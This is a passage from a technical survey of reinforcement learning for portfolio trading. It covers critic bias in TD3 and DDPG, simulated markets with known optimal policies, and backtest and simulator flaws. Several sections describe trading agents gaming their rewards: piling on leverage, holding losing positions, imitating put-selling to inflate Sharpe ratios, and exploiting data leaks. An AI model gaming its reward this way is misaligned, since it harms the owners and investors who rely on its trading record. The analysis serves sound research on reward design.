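Taking the lower of two critics' estimates keeps one critic's overestimate out of the target unless the other critic shares it. Fujimoto and colleagues first tried the double DQN method, but DDPG's networks change so slowly that the current and target versions were too similar to give independent estimates. However, the lower estimate tends to be too low, by an average of 0.56 if both critics are right on average and have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. Fujimoto and colleagues accept this bias because the actor avoids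 undervalued actions and so does not spread the error, but *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) treats it as a problem that remains in TD3. The bias may make a trading agent hold too much cash, because the two critics' estimates will differ less for cash than for a volatile stock.

The critics also learn from the same replay buffer, so their errors are not independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, taking the minimum lowers the target by only 0.18. Should both critics overrate a stock because of the same lucky month, there is hardly anything left for the minimum to correct. (Some later methods make critics more pessimistic still, as a way of constraining the agent.)

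TD3 updates the actor once for every two critic updates, so that the critic can reduce its error before the actor responds. Fujimoto and colleagues found that fast-moving target networks did little harm while the actor stayed fixed, but that value estimates diverged once the actor was learning too. Extra critic updates bring the critic closer to its targets, but those targets still include chance gains and losses from the recorded days.

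The random number $\epsilon$ makes the target average over nearby actions, so an actor gains less from a narrow spike in the critic's estimates, such as one at exactly 0.83. This averaging does not help if the critic overrates every large holding of a stock. In trading, the noise also adds commission costs. Fujimoto and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. At a commission of 0.25%, shifting a portfolio weight at random by that much every day would cost about 0.06% a day, twice the stock's expected excess return in the first example. The critic would be estimating the value of a policy that wastes money on random trades, so a trading developer has to shrink the noise.

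TD3 matched or beat DDPG on nearly all of the seven physics tasks, but the benefit of its twin critics varied by task. On a simulated four-legged robot, TD3 scored 4,185 with them and 850 without. On another task, removing them changed almost nothing, while better settings alone raised DDPG's score from 3,163 to 8,401. In these simulators, the same action in the same state always brings the same reward, so the errors that TD3 reduced came from the networks and the training procedure. A trading agent's critic also has to learn from rewards that are themselves noisy.

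Finance papers have nonetheless adopted TD3 to deal with market noise. *Integrating Large Language Models and Reinforcement Learning for Sentiment-Driven Quantitative Trading* (2025) chose it partly because only about 1,800 trading days were available for training, and argues that TD3's cautious estimates reduce the bias that noisy rewards cause. *Financial Context-Rich Strategy for Actor-Critic based Agents* (2026) likewise argues that using the lower of two estimates protects the agent when noisy data make the market look unusually volatile. Cautious estimates may well prevent some bad trades, but they don't help the agent identify the better stock. Even with 1,800 days of data, the average return of the stock in the first example would have a standard error of 0.024%.

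### A simulated market with a known answer

Nobody can compute the best policy for a real market, so Lu simulated a market in which a formula gives the best policy. The simulated market has three assets modelled on a growth-stock fund, a value-stock fund and a gold fund, with expected returns of 12.4%, 10.5% and 7.2% a year and volatilities of 25.5%, 20.9% and 14.5%. Cash earns 4%. Each day's log returns are independent draws from the same distribution, so past prices do not help predict the next day's returns.

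An episode lasts five years, each of 256 trading days, and the reward is the daily change in the logarithm of wealth. The account starts with only 1,000, so its trades barely move prices. The best policy is to rebalance every day to the same leveraged portfolio, which gives a growth rate of 0.114 a year. The agent has to learn this policy from 184 numbers a day (60 days of prices, its current weights and its wealth), almost none of which matter.

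Even the best portfolio beats cash by an average of only about 0.058% a day, with a standard deviation of 2.4%, so the noise is about 40 times as large as the signal. Lu tried various settings for DDPG, TD3 and Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that adds a bonus for acting randomly. None produced a policy that consistently came close to the optimal growth rate.

To find out why, Lu reduced the problem to two stocks and plotted the critic's estimates as a surface over the two portfolio weights. After more than 10 million steps, equal to about 39,000 years of daily prices, DDPG's surface still had the wrong shape. When Lu replaced each noisy reward with the expected reward for the chosen portfolio, DDPG converged to a good policy. With noisy rewards, neither a larger critic nor one that also estimated the amount of noise solved the problem.

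Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO) did much better. It is an on-policy algorithm, meaning that it learns only from data its current policy has just collected, and it limits how far one update can change that policy. At its best settings it reached a growth rate of 0.100. The result depended heavily on a parameter $\lambda$, which sets how much PPO relies on collected rewards rather than on its critic's estimates. Growth was −0.388 at $\lambda = 0$, where PPO uses one day's reward and the critic's estimate for everything after that, and 0.079 at $\lambda = 1$, where it uses all the rewards up to the end of the episode. The best values of $\lambda$ were between 0.8 and 0.9. Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C), the other on-policy algorithm that Lu tried, showed the same pattern. DDPG probably failed partly because its target also contains only one day's reward, though the comparison is imperfect because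 PPO's critic values states and DDPG's values actions.

PPO's success required an absurd amount of data:

| Training steps | Equivalent in daily prices | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 390 years | −0.133 |
| 500,000 | 1,950 years | 0.010 |
| 1 million | 3,900 years | 0.065 |
| 2 million | almost 8,000 years | 0.090 |
| 4 million | 15,600 years | 0.104 |

After the equivalent of nearly 2,000 years, PPO was still earning less than the 0.040 it would have earned by holding only cash. Even an agent with a high score may not have found the right weights, because growth changes slowly near the optimum. An agent holding half the optimal amount of each fund would still grow at about 0.096. This also means the critic has only a slight slope to detect.

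Lu also simulated a market that switches between a rising and a falling regime. On its own, PPO learned a single compromise portfolio for both. It learned to switch only after Lu added a statistical model that inferred the current regime from past returns. It then reached 0.161, compared with 0.232 for a policy that is always given the true regime.

### Why other simulated traders succeeded

Chaouki and colleagues got near-optimal results from DDPG agents trained on rewards without noise. Lu's DDPG agent also succeeded under that condition, so the apparent disagreement between their results is about what happens when rewards are noisy.

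Chaouki and colleagues repeated each experiment with noisy returns and scored the trained agents on their noise-free rewards. When costs grew with the square of the trade, the 16 agents averaged 88% of the reference strategy's reward, and the worst earned 61%. With proportional costs, the average was 71% and the worst was 53%. With a cap on positions, the agents that converged averaged 93%, but some diverged despite the added penalty that had kept training stable without noise. DDPG still learned a good part of each strategy, much more than it did in Lu's market.

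Brini and Tantari also simulated predictable returns with a known best strategy, but they tested double DQN and PPO instead of DDPG. On average, double DQN came close to the best strategy's profit about halfway through its 300,000 training steps. PPO also came close, with more variation between agents.

| | Lu | Chaouki and colleagues | Brini and Tantari |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Noise relative to signal** | About 40 to 1 | 10 to 1, or 4 to 1 with capped positions | At most about 4 to 1 |
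| **Market information in the state** | 60 days of prices | The predictable part of the next return | The latest return |
| **Trading costs** | Almost none | Substantial | Rise with the square of the trade |
| **Reward** | Growth in log wealth | Profit minus costs, with a risk penalty or a position cap | Profit minus costs and a risk penalty |
| **Outcome with noise** | DDPG fails, PPO comes close | DDPG gets 71% to 93% of the best reward | Double DQN and PPO come close |

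Signal strength probably explains most of the difference. The number of observations an agent needs grows with the square of the noise-to-signal ratio, so a ratio of 40 requires about 16 times as much data as a ratio of 10. If each step in Chaouki and colleagues' simulation were a day, a trader who followed the predictor without paying costs would have an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.6, or 3.7 in the setting with a cap. The best portfolio in Lu's market has a Sharpe ratio of 0.39.

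The signal is stronger still in Brini and Tantari's simulation. They give its half-life as 350 steps, which would make the predictable part of a return larger than the unpredictable part, but the formula in their appendix implies a much shorter half-life and noise about four times the signal. They report that their method performs poorly when a signal is very noisy and fades within ten days. They also set the range of allowed trades based on the best strategy's trades, which a real trader would not know.

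The difficulty of learning also depends on the state. Chaouki and colleagues gave DDPG two numbers, its position and the predictable part of the next return, so the agent only had to learn how to trade on a forecast. An agent that receives only past prices must also learn to forecast, and it must use the same noisy rewards to learn which inputs to ignore.

Costs and risk penalties complicate the best strategy, but they also give the critic something dependable to learn. A commission is the same every time the agent makes the same trade, and a penalty on the squared position always discourages large holdings. Chaouki and colleagues noticed that their agents first learned to follow the signal and keep costs down, and refined their control of risk later. Lu's log reward also discourages excessive positions, but only through the losses they cause, so the agent has to learn this from the returns.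 Lu's market also had almost no costs, so DDPG's estimate of future value was of no use and only added error to each target.

The setting Chaouki and colleagues simulated resembles that of a firm that already has a good forecast and wants an agent to trade on it at low cost. A developer who trains DDPG on a few years of daily prices, hoping it will learn which stocks to buy, faces a problem much closer to Lu's market but has only about a thousandth of the data that PPO needed there.

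### Noisy critics in recent finance research

Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the problem also appears outside Lu's simplified market. In *Mitigating Bias in Low-SNR Financial Reinforcement Learning via Quantum Representations*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained SAC on six technology stocks and index funds, using prices from 2013 to 2018, and compared the critic's estimates with the rewards the agent collected on later dates. The estimates were too high by 26.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 81.8 between training runs, so in some runs they were very far from the actual rewards. SAC already takes the lower of two critics' estimates to limit overestimation, but Liu and colleagues argue that such corrections come too late, because by then the noise has already distorted the network's internal representation of the market.

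Their own remedy passes the inputs through a small quantum circuit, which cut the average error to 0.0004. But layer normalisation, a standard way of rescaling the signals inside a network, brought it down to −0.002, and both figures had a standard deviation of 0.05. The critic therefore seems to have become steadier because the network's internal values stayed within bounds, which does not require a quantum circuit.

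The study also shows why profits are a poor measure of a critic's accuracy. One variant overestimated by about two trillion on average because training failed badly in some runs, yet it earned 144% in the backtest, compared with 117% for plain SAC. Prices rose strongly in the test period, and buying and holding earned 89%. DDPG and TD3 finished within about two percentage points of each other, a negligible difference given how much individual runs varied.

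Another option is to do without the critic. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Option Hedging* (Neagu, Godin and Kosseim, 2025) compared eight algorithms on a simulated task in which the seller of an option holds some of the underlying stock to offset possible losses. The best-performing method, which has no critic, simulates whole years of trading, computes the loss at the end and adjusts the actor directly to reduce it. It was the only method to beat the standard hedging formula. PPO came second, and DDPG and TD3 both did worse than the formula. Neagu and colleagues suggest that sparse rewards may explain the ranking, since the agent received only one reward after twelve monthly decisions. A portfolio agent is rewarded daily, so the ranking may not carry over to it.

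*Is Deep Hedging Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) classifies this approach as "actor-only", with no value function and no targets built from earlier estimates. The actor therefore has no critic to exploit, but it can still overfit to noise in its training prices and hack a badly chosen reward.

### An obstacle that comes before reward hacking

An actor that exploits the critic's errors resembles an agent hacking its reward. In both cases, optimisation raises a proxy without raising the objective it stands for. One could fairly call critic exploitation the same problem one level down, with the critic's estimate as the proxy and the reward as the objective.

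Even so, the failure in Lu's experiment was not reward hacking as defined by either Skalse and colleagues or Laidlaw and colleagues. Both definitions concern an agent that earns more of the reward its developer chose while serving the owner worse, but Lu's DDPG agents failed to earn that reward. Removing the noise helped, but making the reward more faithful to the owner's wishes would not have, because growth in log wealth was both the reward and the true objective in that simulation.

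A poor learner can also make a bad reward look harmless. The best policy in Lu's market borrows so heavily that its volatility is about 39% a year, and it would lose 24% or more in roughly one year out of six. An owner with a 15% drawdown limit would not accept that, but the conflict stays hidden while the agent cannot learn the policy. If the developer switches to a better algorithm or finds a stronger signal, the agent may start to earn the reward and break the owner's limit by doing so.

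## Choosing the reward: what portfolio return leaves out

Once an agent can learn to earn its reward, its behaviour depends on what the reward measures. Developers can reward a trading agent for simple return, log return, booked profit, the Sharpe ratio, or return minus a penalty for drawdowns. Each of these measures omits something that matters to an investor, and an agent that exploits the omission leaves signs in its trading record.

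### Simple return

Simple return is another name for portfolio return. With $W$ for the account value after costs, it is

$$r_t = \frac{W_t}{W_{t-1}} - 1.$$

Moody and Saffell (1998), in *Reinforcement Learning for Trading*, call profit the most natural measure for a trader who is insensitive to risk. An agent trained on simple return is also insensitive to risk, because the average reward does not depend on how widely returns vary around it.

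Suppose a stock fund earns 6% a year more than cash on average, with a volatility (the standard deviation of its yearly return) of 20%, and the agent can borrow at the cash rate. If the agent holds $L$ times the account's value in the fund, its expected excess return is $6\% \times L$, which rises with every unit of leverage. The account's long-run growth does not. For a single fund, Lu's formula for the growth of log wealth gives a growth rate above cash of

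$$g(L) = 0.06L - \tfrac{1}{2}(0.20)^2L^2.$$

| Leverage | Expected excess return | Growth above cash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 4% |
| 1.5 | 9% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 12% | 4% |
| 3 | 18% | 0% |
| 4 | 24% | −8% |

Growth peaks at 1.5 times leverage, falls back to the cash rate at 3 times, and is below the cash rate beyond that. The squared term appears because gains and losses compound. An agent that gains 60% and then loses 50% receives rewards of 0.6 and −0.5, which add up to 0.1, but its account is down 20%.

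After 20 years at three times leverage, the average account is worth about 37 times as much as a cash account. A few very large accounts pull up that average. Only about 9% of accounts reach it, and half end up worth less than the cash account. An agent trained on simple return would still choose four times leverage over three if its limits allowed it.

An agent that cannot borrow has a milder version of the problem. Expected simple return is a weighted average of the assets' expected returns, so before costs the agent maximizes its reward by putting the whole account into the asset with the highest estimated return. Often that estimate is the highest only because of luck. In the trading record, the weights stay at their limits even when volatility rises, and the rewards can sum to a positive number while the account loses money.

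### Log return

The logarithm of the growth factor,

$$r_t = \ln\frac{W_t}{W_{t-1}},$$

removes the mismatch between the sum of the rewards and the final account value. Choosing bets to maximise its average is known as the Kelly criterion. Lu explains why this average suits an investor better. The expected value of wealth is an average over many independent histories, as if someone could reset the market and replay it. An investor lives through only one history, and over a long enough time its growth rate approaches the expected log return. In the example above, an agent that maximised log return would stop at 1.5 times leverage.

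This would still be too risky for many owners, as would the best portfolio in Lu's market. Its volatility is 30%, and in this model the chance that the account ever falls to a fraction $x$ of its starting value, measured against a cash account, is exactly $x$. It therefore has a 50% chance of ever halving and an 85% chance of ever falling 15% below its start. If the owner measures a 15% limit from the highest point so far, the account is certain to break it eventually. Cutting leverage to 0.75 would keep three quarters of the extra growth and lower the chance of halving to 12.5%, but a log return reward gives the agent no reason to reduce leverage.

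The best leverage also depends on the fund's expected excess return, which is hard to estimate. If the true excess return is 3% instead of an estimated 6%, an account at 1.5 times leverage grows no faster than cash. Signs of this problem are leverage that rises and falls with recent return estimates, and deep drawdowns in an account that is otherwise growing.

### Booked profit

If the agent sells $n_i$ shares of stock $i$ at price $p_i$, having bought them at $c_i$, its booked profit is

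$$r_t = \sum_i n_i\,(p_i - c_i).$$

Suppose an agent with $10,000 buys 50 shares in each of two stocks at $100. One rises to $110 and the other falls to $70. The agent sells the winner and collects a reward of $500, although the account is now worth $9,000. It then splits the $5,500 in cash equally between two more stocks, one of which rises 10% while the other falls 30%. Selling the new winner adds $275 to the reward. The rewards total $775, while the account has fallen to $8,450. If the agent had sold everything, its total reward would have been -$1,550.

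An agent can earn a reward based on realized gains without any ability to pick stocks. In the standard model of random prices with no expected gain, a $100 share reaches $110 at some point with probability 100/110, or about 91%. An agent that always sells at $110 and never sells lower realizes an average gain of $9.09 a share. The other 9% of shares eventually lose nearly everything, which averages to a loss of $9.09 across all shares that the reward leaves out. Requiring the agent to close all its positions eventually may not help much, because at a discount factor of 0.99, a loss realized 500 trading days from now counts for less than 1% of its size.

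An agent rewarded only for realised gains can learn to sell winning positions and hold losing ones, a habit that behavioural economists call the disposition effect in human investors. Its record shows almost only winning trades, while its unsold losing positions accumulate and its cash balance shrinks. Marking positions to market removes this incentive because the reward then includes unrealised losses.

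### The Sharpe ratio, one step at a time

The Sharpe ratio summarises a whole record, so nobody can compute it from a single day. Moody and Saffell solved this by keeping a running average $A$ of returns and a running average $B$ of squared returns, in which each new return $R_t$ gets a small weight $\eta$. The reward, which they call the *differential Sharpe ratio*, measures how much the new return changes the running Sharpe ratio:

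$$D_t = \frac{B_{t-1}(R_t - A_{t-1}) - \tfrac{1}{2}A_{t-1}(R_t^2 - B_{t-1})}{(B_{t-1} - A_{t-1}^2)^{3/2}}.$$

Let $z$ be the number of standard deviations by which the return exceeds its running average, and $S$ the running ratio of average to standard deviation. The formula then simplifies to

$$D = z - \tfrac{1}{2}S\,(z^2 - 1).$$

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation* (2026) uses this reward on the grounds that most modern portfolio managers aim for risk-adjusted rather than raw returns. It sets $\eta$ to about 1/252, so the running averages cover roughly the past year.

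When $S$ is positive, the reward peaks at $z = 1/S$ and falls for any larger gain. If an agent has averaged 1% a month with a standard deviation of 2%, then $S = 0.5$ and a monthly gain of 5% earns the highest reward. A gain of 9% earns no more reward than a gain of 1%. The agent can therefore improve its score by giving up its largest gains, for instance by selling whatever has just risen sharply.

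When $S$ is negative, the squared term changes sign and large moves in either direction add to the reward. An agent that has been losing money can then raise its expected reward by taking on more leverage. Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002), in *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, found the same incentive for human managers whose investors judge them by the Sharpe ratio of their whole record. If the average excess return so far is negative, the manager's best strategy for the rest of the period is extreme leverage. After a good start, the best strategy is to keep the expected return close to the past average. *Implications of Sharpe Ratio as a Performance Measure in Multi-Period Settings* also finds that such managers take more risk after bad results and less after good ones, and that their short-term focus costs long-term investors a significant amount.

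The Sharpe ratio also can't be used to choose the overall size of positions. Doubling every position doubles both the average excess return and the standard deviation, so a low-risk portfolio and a high-risk one can have the same ratio.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Stock Portfolio Optimization* (Le, 2020) trained a DDPG agent on log return after costs, plus a bonus for holding assets with a high recent ratio of return to volatility. The bonus uses only past prices, so it can be calculated exactly when the agent chooses its portfolio weights, while the return is still unknown and mostly noise. A stock that has risen 5% over the measurement window, with a daily standard deviation of 1%, has a ratio of 5, while a 1% gain the next day adds about 0.01 to the log return. Unless the bonus has a tiny coefficient, the agent will mostly learn to hold whatever has recently risen smoothly. The bonus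 also scores each asset separately, so it doesn't account for whether several are likely to fall together.

### Selling insurance against disasters

A strategy can also hide its risk in an event that has not happened yet. Suppose a strategy earns 1% in most months but has a 2% chance each month of losing 60%. Its average monthly return is

$$0.98 \times 1\% - 0.02 \times 60\% = -0.22\%.$$

The chance of avoiding the loss for two years is $0.98^{24}$, or about 62%, so most two-year records show a steady gain of 1% a month. If ordinary fluctuations added a monthly standard deviation of 1%, such a record would have an annual Sharpe ratio of about 3.5 before subtracting the cash rate. An agent trained on such a record would favour the strategy under any of the rewards above, including log return, because the data don't include the loss.

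*Risk Management for Hedge Funds* (Lo, 2001) shows how convincing such a record can look. Lo, a finance professor at MIT, invented a fund called Capital Decimation Partners and computed what it would have earned at actual market prices from January 1992 to December 1999. The fund only sold put options on the S&P 500 index. A put pays its buyer if the index falls below a set level, which for this fund was about 7% below the index's level at the time of sale. Selling puts is therefore like selling insurance against a market fall.

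| | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Annual Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Losing months out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Total return | 2,721% | 367% |

The fund lost 18.3% in August 1998 and 16.2% in September, after Russia defaulted on its debt, but still finished the year up 87.3%. No fall in the period was severe enough to ruin the fund.

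Lo's second invented fund matters more for a DDPG agent because such agents usually cannot trade options. The fund produces the payoff of a sold put using only stock and borrowed cash, by buying more as the price falls and selling as it recovers. In Lo's example, the fund goes from 5,850 shares to 33,013 in a week as the price falls from $40.25 to $36.50. An agent can learn to trade this way from any period in which most falls soon reversed. Its trading record would show positions that grow as prices drop, with many small gains and an occasional very large loss.

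More data would help, but the amount needed is unrealistic. Lo calculates that it takes 475 years of observations to estimate the probability of an event that happens in 5% of years, with a standard error of one percentage point.

Goetzmann and colleagues showed that an investor with no forecasting skill gets the highest possible Sharpe ratio from a payoff that limits large gains and accepts rare, severe losses. This holds even when everyone knows the true probabilities. With an interest rate of 5%, holding only a stock with an expected return of 15% and volatility of 15% gives a Sharpe ratio of 0.631. Selling call options against the stock, which gives away most of the gain above a set price, raises the ratio to 0.731. Selling puts as well raises it to 0.743, close to the theoretical maximum of 0.748.

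They also simulated the opposite case, an analyst who always knows which companies in an industry will do best over the coming year. The analyst's portfolios never have a losing year and typically earn about 64%. But about half of the industry portfolios have Sharpe ratios of around 3 or less, because the gains vary in size and the ratio counts unusually good years as risk.

Goetzmann and colleagues cite press reports about Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund that in 1998 claimed the highest Sharpe ratio in its industry. Its success appears to have come partly from selling puts on US share indices. The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million with the fund.

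Foster and Young (2007) proved in *The Hedge Fund Game* how easily an unskilled manager can imitate a skilled one. The manager sells options that pay a fixed sum if a price falls below a set level, and adds the proceeds to the fund. To multiply a year's return by $x$, the manager accepts a probability of at most $1 - 1/x$ of losing everything. The chance of matching a skilled manager who beats the benchmark by 10% a year for five years is therefore at least $1/1.1^5$, or 62%.

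Hedge fund managers typically collect 1% to 2% of assets each year plus 20% of any excess return, and they rarely have to pay anything back after a loss. Foster and Young show that under such a contract, an unskilled manager who imitates a skilled one expects to earn at least as much in fees per dollar of expected return. Delaying bonuses, making managers invest their own money, or paying bonuses only when the fund passes its previous peak does not fully separate skilled managers from imitators. A trading agent earns no fees, but a developer who trains many agents and keeps the one with the best record has the same problem as a fund's investors in telling skill from imitation.

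Goetzmann and colleagues looked for a better measure in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (2007). They found that managers can substantially inflate popular measures even when trading costs are high, and that under certain conditions a measure exists that managers cannot inflate in this way. It resembles the average of a *power utility*, which a developer could also use as a step-by-step reward:

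$$u_t = \frac{(1+r_t)^{1-\rho} - 1}{1-\rho}.$$

A larger $\rho$ means a stronger dislike of losses, and as $\rho$ approaches 1 the formula becomes log return. In the leverage example, the best leverage is $1.5/\rho$, so an owner who wanted half the account in the fund could set $\rho$ to 3. Raising $\rho$ also makes large losses count for more. A 60% loss cancels the reward from 60 months of 1% gains under simple return, 92 months under log return and about 266 months under power utility with $\rho = 3$. *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk* confirms that the measure penalises funds for exposure to rare, large losses. But it cannot penalise a loss that is not yet in the data, so the hidden-loss strategy still looks excellent in 62% of two-year records.

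### Return less a drawdown penalty

Since investors often set their limits in terms of drawdown, some developers subtract a drawdown penalty from the reward. *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions* (2026) trains a PPO agent on 30 stocks with

$$r_t = \lambda\,\frac{W_t - W_{t-1}}{W_0} - \alpha\left(\frac{W_{\text{peak}} - W_t}{W_{\text{peak}}}\right)^2,$$

where $W_0$ is the starting value, $W_{\text{peak}}$ is the highest value so far, $\lambda = 0.0001$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. The paper argues that squaring the drawdown encourages the agent to protect its gains.

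With the coefficients as printed, the penalty far outweighs the reward for gains. Gaining 1% of the starting value adds one millionth to the reward, while a 10% drawdown subtracts one thousandth every day until the account recovers. A drawdown of 0.3% is enough to cancel the 1% gain. An agent that maximised this formula would hold almost only cash at the start, so a long record of tiny positions would suggest that the penalty is too strong.

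Once the account is below its peak, a drawdown penalty meant to reduce risk can lead the agent to take more risk as its losses grow. Moving to cash would freeze the drawdown, so the agent would still incur the penalty every day. Over the next step alone, and ignoring the small reward for gains, the penalty is lowest when the amount invested equals the dollar shortfall from the peak times the ratio of expected excess return to variance. That ratio is $0.06/0.04 = 1.5$ for the fund in the leverage example. The agent would therefore invest 15% of the peak value at a 10% drawdown, and 60% of the peak value, which is everything it has left, at a 40% drawdown.

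*Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* (2026) penalises only increases in drawdown. It subtracts $\eta_{\text{dd}}(\Delta \text{DD}_t)^2$ from the differential Sharpe ratio, where $\Delta \text{DD}_t$ is the day's increase in drawdown, or zero if there was none, and $\eta_{\text{dd}}$ sets the size of the penalty. This removes the penalty for staying below the peak, but it penalises slow losses much less than sudden ones. The penalty for a 20% drawdown in one day is $0.04\,\eta_{\text{dd}}$. If the same drawdown is spread evenly over 20 days, the total penalty is $0.002\,\eta_{\text{dd}}$, a twentieth as much. An agent could therefore exceed a 20% limit through a long, steady decline without a large penalty, and the problem would be visible only in its account value.

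Adding more terms to the reward creates more ways to exploit it. *A Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading* (2025) combines annual return and a penalty for downside volatility with two terms that divide a measure of performance by *beta*, the portfolio's sensitivity to the market. One of these is the Treynor ratio, and Goetzmann and colleagues had already pointed out that a manager can make it as large as they like by reducing beta. If a portfolio beats its benchmark by 2%, dividing that by beta gives 0.04 at a beta of 0.5 and 2 at a beta of 0.01. A developer who uses this reward has to set a minimum for beta, or the agent can raise its score by finding a portfolio whose measured beta happens to be close to zero.

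### Which of these strategies require intent?

Lo describes selling puts as a well-known trick of unscrupulous managers who want to build an impressive record quickly. But a manager can also sell puts in good faith. Foster and Young point out that some managers are con artists and others are lucky traders who believe they have skill, and that investors end up with essentially the same outcome. *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk* also notes that managers who take such risks are not necessarily trying to distort their results.

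An agent can learn any of the strategies described so far without intent, and without any concept of an investor or a misleading record. As Dharna and colleagues observe, reward hacking often consists of optimising the objective exactly as the developer specified it. Gradient updates can lead an agent to use maximum leverage, keep its losing stocks or buy more as prices fall, simply because those actions raised the estimated reward in training.

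Foster and Young say that an auditor might detect their imitation strategy, but that a manager could easily disguise it. By contrast, an agent rewarded only for returns gains nothing from disguising its strategy, so ordinary training does not encourage it to do so. The strategy may still be hard to recognise. Lo's second fund reports every position, but an investor who looks at 500 changing stock holdings is unlikely to notice that together they amount to selling insurance.

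Human managers have also gamed the prices that investors use to judge them. In *Leaning for the Tape*, Carhart and colleagues (2002) found that mutual fund managers inflated their results at the end of each quarter with last-minute purchases of stocks they already held. An optimiser could find the same tactic without sharing the managers' intent, but only if its own orders moved the prices that determine its reward.

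### Do risk-adjusted rewards produce better traders?

Moody and colleagues (1998), in *Performance functions and reinforcement learning for trading systems and portfolios*, found that training on the differential Sharpe ratio gave more consistent results than training on profit for an agent that could buy or sell short. Portfolio agents trained on the ratio also earned better risk-adjusted returns than those trained on profit. Moody and Saffell also used the differential Sharpe ratio to train a system that switched between the S&P 500 and Treasury bills. With trading costs of 0.5%, the system had a Sharpe ratio of 0.83 from 1970 to 1994, compared with 0.34 for holding the index.

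More recent results suggest the opposite. Liu and Yang (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Factor Investment*, trained PPO and DDPG agents to buy and sell short the 200 largest US stocks, and tested them on monthly data from 2000 to 2020. They compared log return with the differential Sharpe ratio and with a similar reward that counts only negative returns as risk.

| Training reward | PPO return | PPO Sharpe | DDPG return | DDPG Sharpe |
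|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log return | 24.6% | 0.94 | 6.3% | 0.42 |
| Differential Sharpe | 6.3% | 0.41 | −0.9% | 0.03 |
| Differential downside | 22.6% | 0.85 | 8.2% | 0.62 |

Using the Sharpe ratio as the reward produced the lowest Sharpe ratio for both algorithms. For DDPG, the downside reward did better than log return on every measure Liu and Yang report, although they write that log return was always the best reward. They averaged the portfolios of five training runs into one, so their results do not show how much individual runs differed, and the smaller gaps in the table may be due to chance.

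*The use of Reinforcement Learning in Algorithmic Trading* (Bertašius, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared more kinds of reward on a single task. The agents used DQN to trade euros against dollars at 15-minute intervals, with five training runs for each reward. The agent rewarded for changes in account value gained 9.3% on average, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.14 and a maximum drawdown of about $765 on a $10,000 account. The agent trained on the best risk-adjusted reward, a version of the Sharpe ratio that counts only downside volatility, gained 2.2%, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.30 and a drawdown of about $1,000. Bertašius concludes that risk-adjusted rewards reduced drawdowns, but the drawdown was larger for this agent than for the one rewarded for changes in account value.

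An agent rewarded for a weighted mixture of profit, volatility, costs and drawdown gained 6.6% with a maximum drawdown of about $396, roughly half that of the profit-only agent. It also made 959 trades, compared with the profit-only agent's 186. Bertašius's thesis describes a commission in its simulator but later lists transaction costs among the things it left out, so the advantage might not survive in a real account. Bertašius also chose the version of each agent that performed best on the test data, which makes all the results look better than they would be on new data.

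Differences in training methods may explain why the early and recent results disagree. Moody and Saffell's system had no critic and directly calculated how changes in its parameters would affect the differential Sharpe ratio. Liu and Yang's agents use a critic, but their state contains only market factors and omits the running averages $A$ and $B$ that determine the reward. The same portfolio in the same state can therefore earn a high reward one month and a low one the next, depending on past returns that are missing from the critic's input. Bertašius's risk-adjusted rewards have a related problem, because they use the last 100 returns and the agent's latest action affects only one of them, so most of each reward reflects earlier decisions. Log return and changes in account value avoid both problems because they depend only on the latest step. A developer could test this explanation by adding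 $A$ and $B$ to the state and retraining Liu and Yang's agents.

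## Testing on past prices and in simulators

Most evidence about trading agents comes from backtests, in which a developer runs an agent on past prices. A backtest measures skill only if the agent hasn't been tuned to the same prices, but usually it has been tuned twice. First, the agent trains in a simulator built from recorded prices, which reinforces any behaviour that earns reward there, including behaviour that depends on the simulator's mistakes. The developer then trains many agents with different random seeds, rewards and settings, tests them on several periods and keeps the best result. This selection also optimises a proxy reward, the backtest score.

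### Flaws an agent can earn from

Five common simulator shortcuts can each reward an agent for something it could not do in a real market, so an agent can exploit a simulator that has no unusual bugs.

An agent can exploit a backtest most directly when its inputs contain future data. Suppose a developer divides each stock's prices by their average over the whole data set. An early price far below that average then signals that higher prices came later, and the agent can learn to buy on that signal. To check for such a leak, the developer can delete everything after a chosen date, rebuild the inputs and run the agent to get that day's portfolio weights. A trained DDPG actor has no randomness, so these weights should match those in the backtest exactly. If they differ, some input depended on later data. This check misses numbers that the developer chose with hindsight and typed into the code,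 so the developer also needs to record when and how they chose each hard-coded number.

Leaving out delisted stocks is a subtler form of hindsight. If 2% of stocks become worthless each year and the rest gain 10% on average, the true average gain is $0.98 \times 1.10 - 1 = 7.8\%$, but a data set of survivors shows 10%. The inflated average helps every strategy. The agent can also learn that buying more of a collapsing stock is safe, because no stock in the data ever becomes worthless. The remedy is to rebuild the list of tradable stocks from what was listed on each date and keep every failed stock in the data until its last price. A ten-year data set of several hundred stocks without a single bankruptcy almost certainly contains only survivors.

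Many simulators also fill orders at the closing price. Yang and colleagues do this, and their agent's inputs include the same closing price, so it trades at a price it has already seen. Suppose buyers offer $99.95 for a stock and sellers ask $100.05, and the last trade of the day is equally likely at either price. After a close at $99.95, the next close is $0.05 higher on average, although the stock's value has not changed. An agent that holds the stock only after low closes would appear to earn about 6% a year. In a real account it would buy at $100.05 and sell at $99.95, losing 0.1% on each round trip. Filling orders at the next day's open, with purchases at the sellers' price and sales at the buyers' price, removes this false profit.

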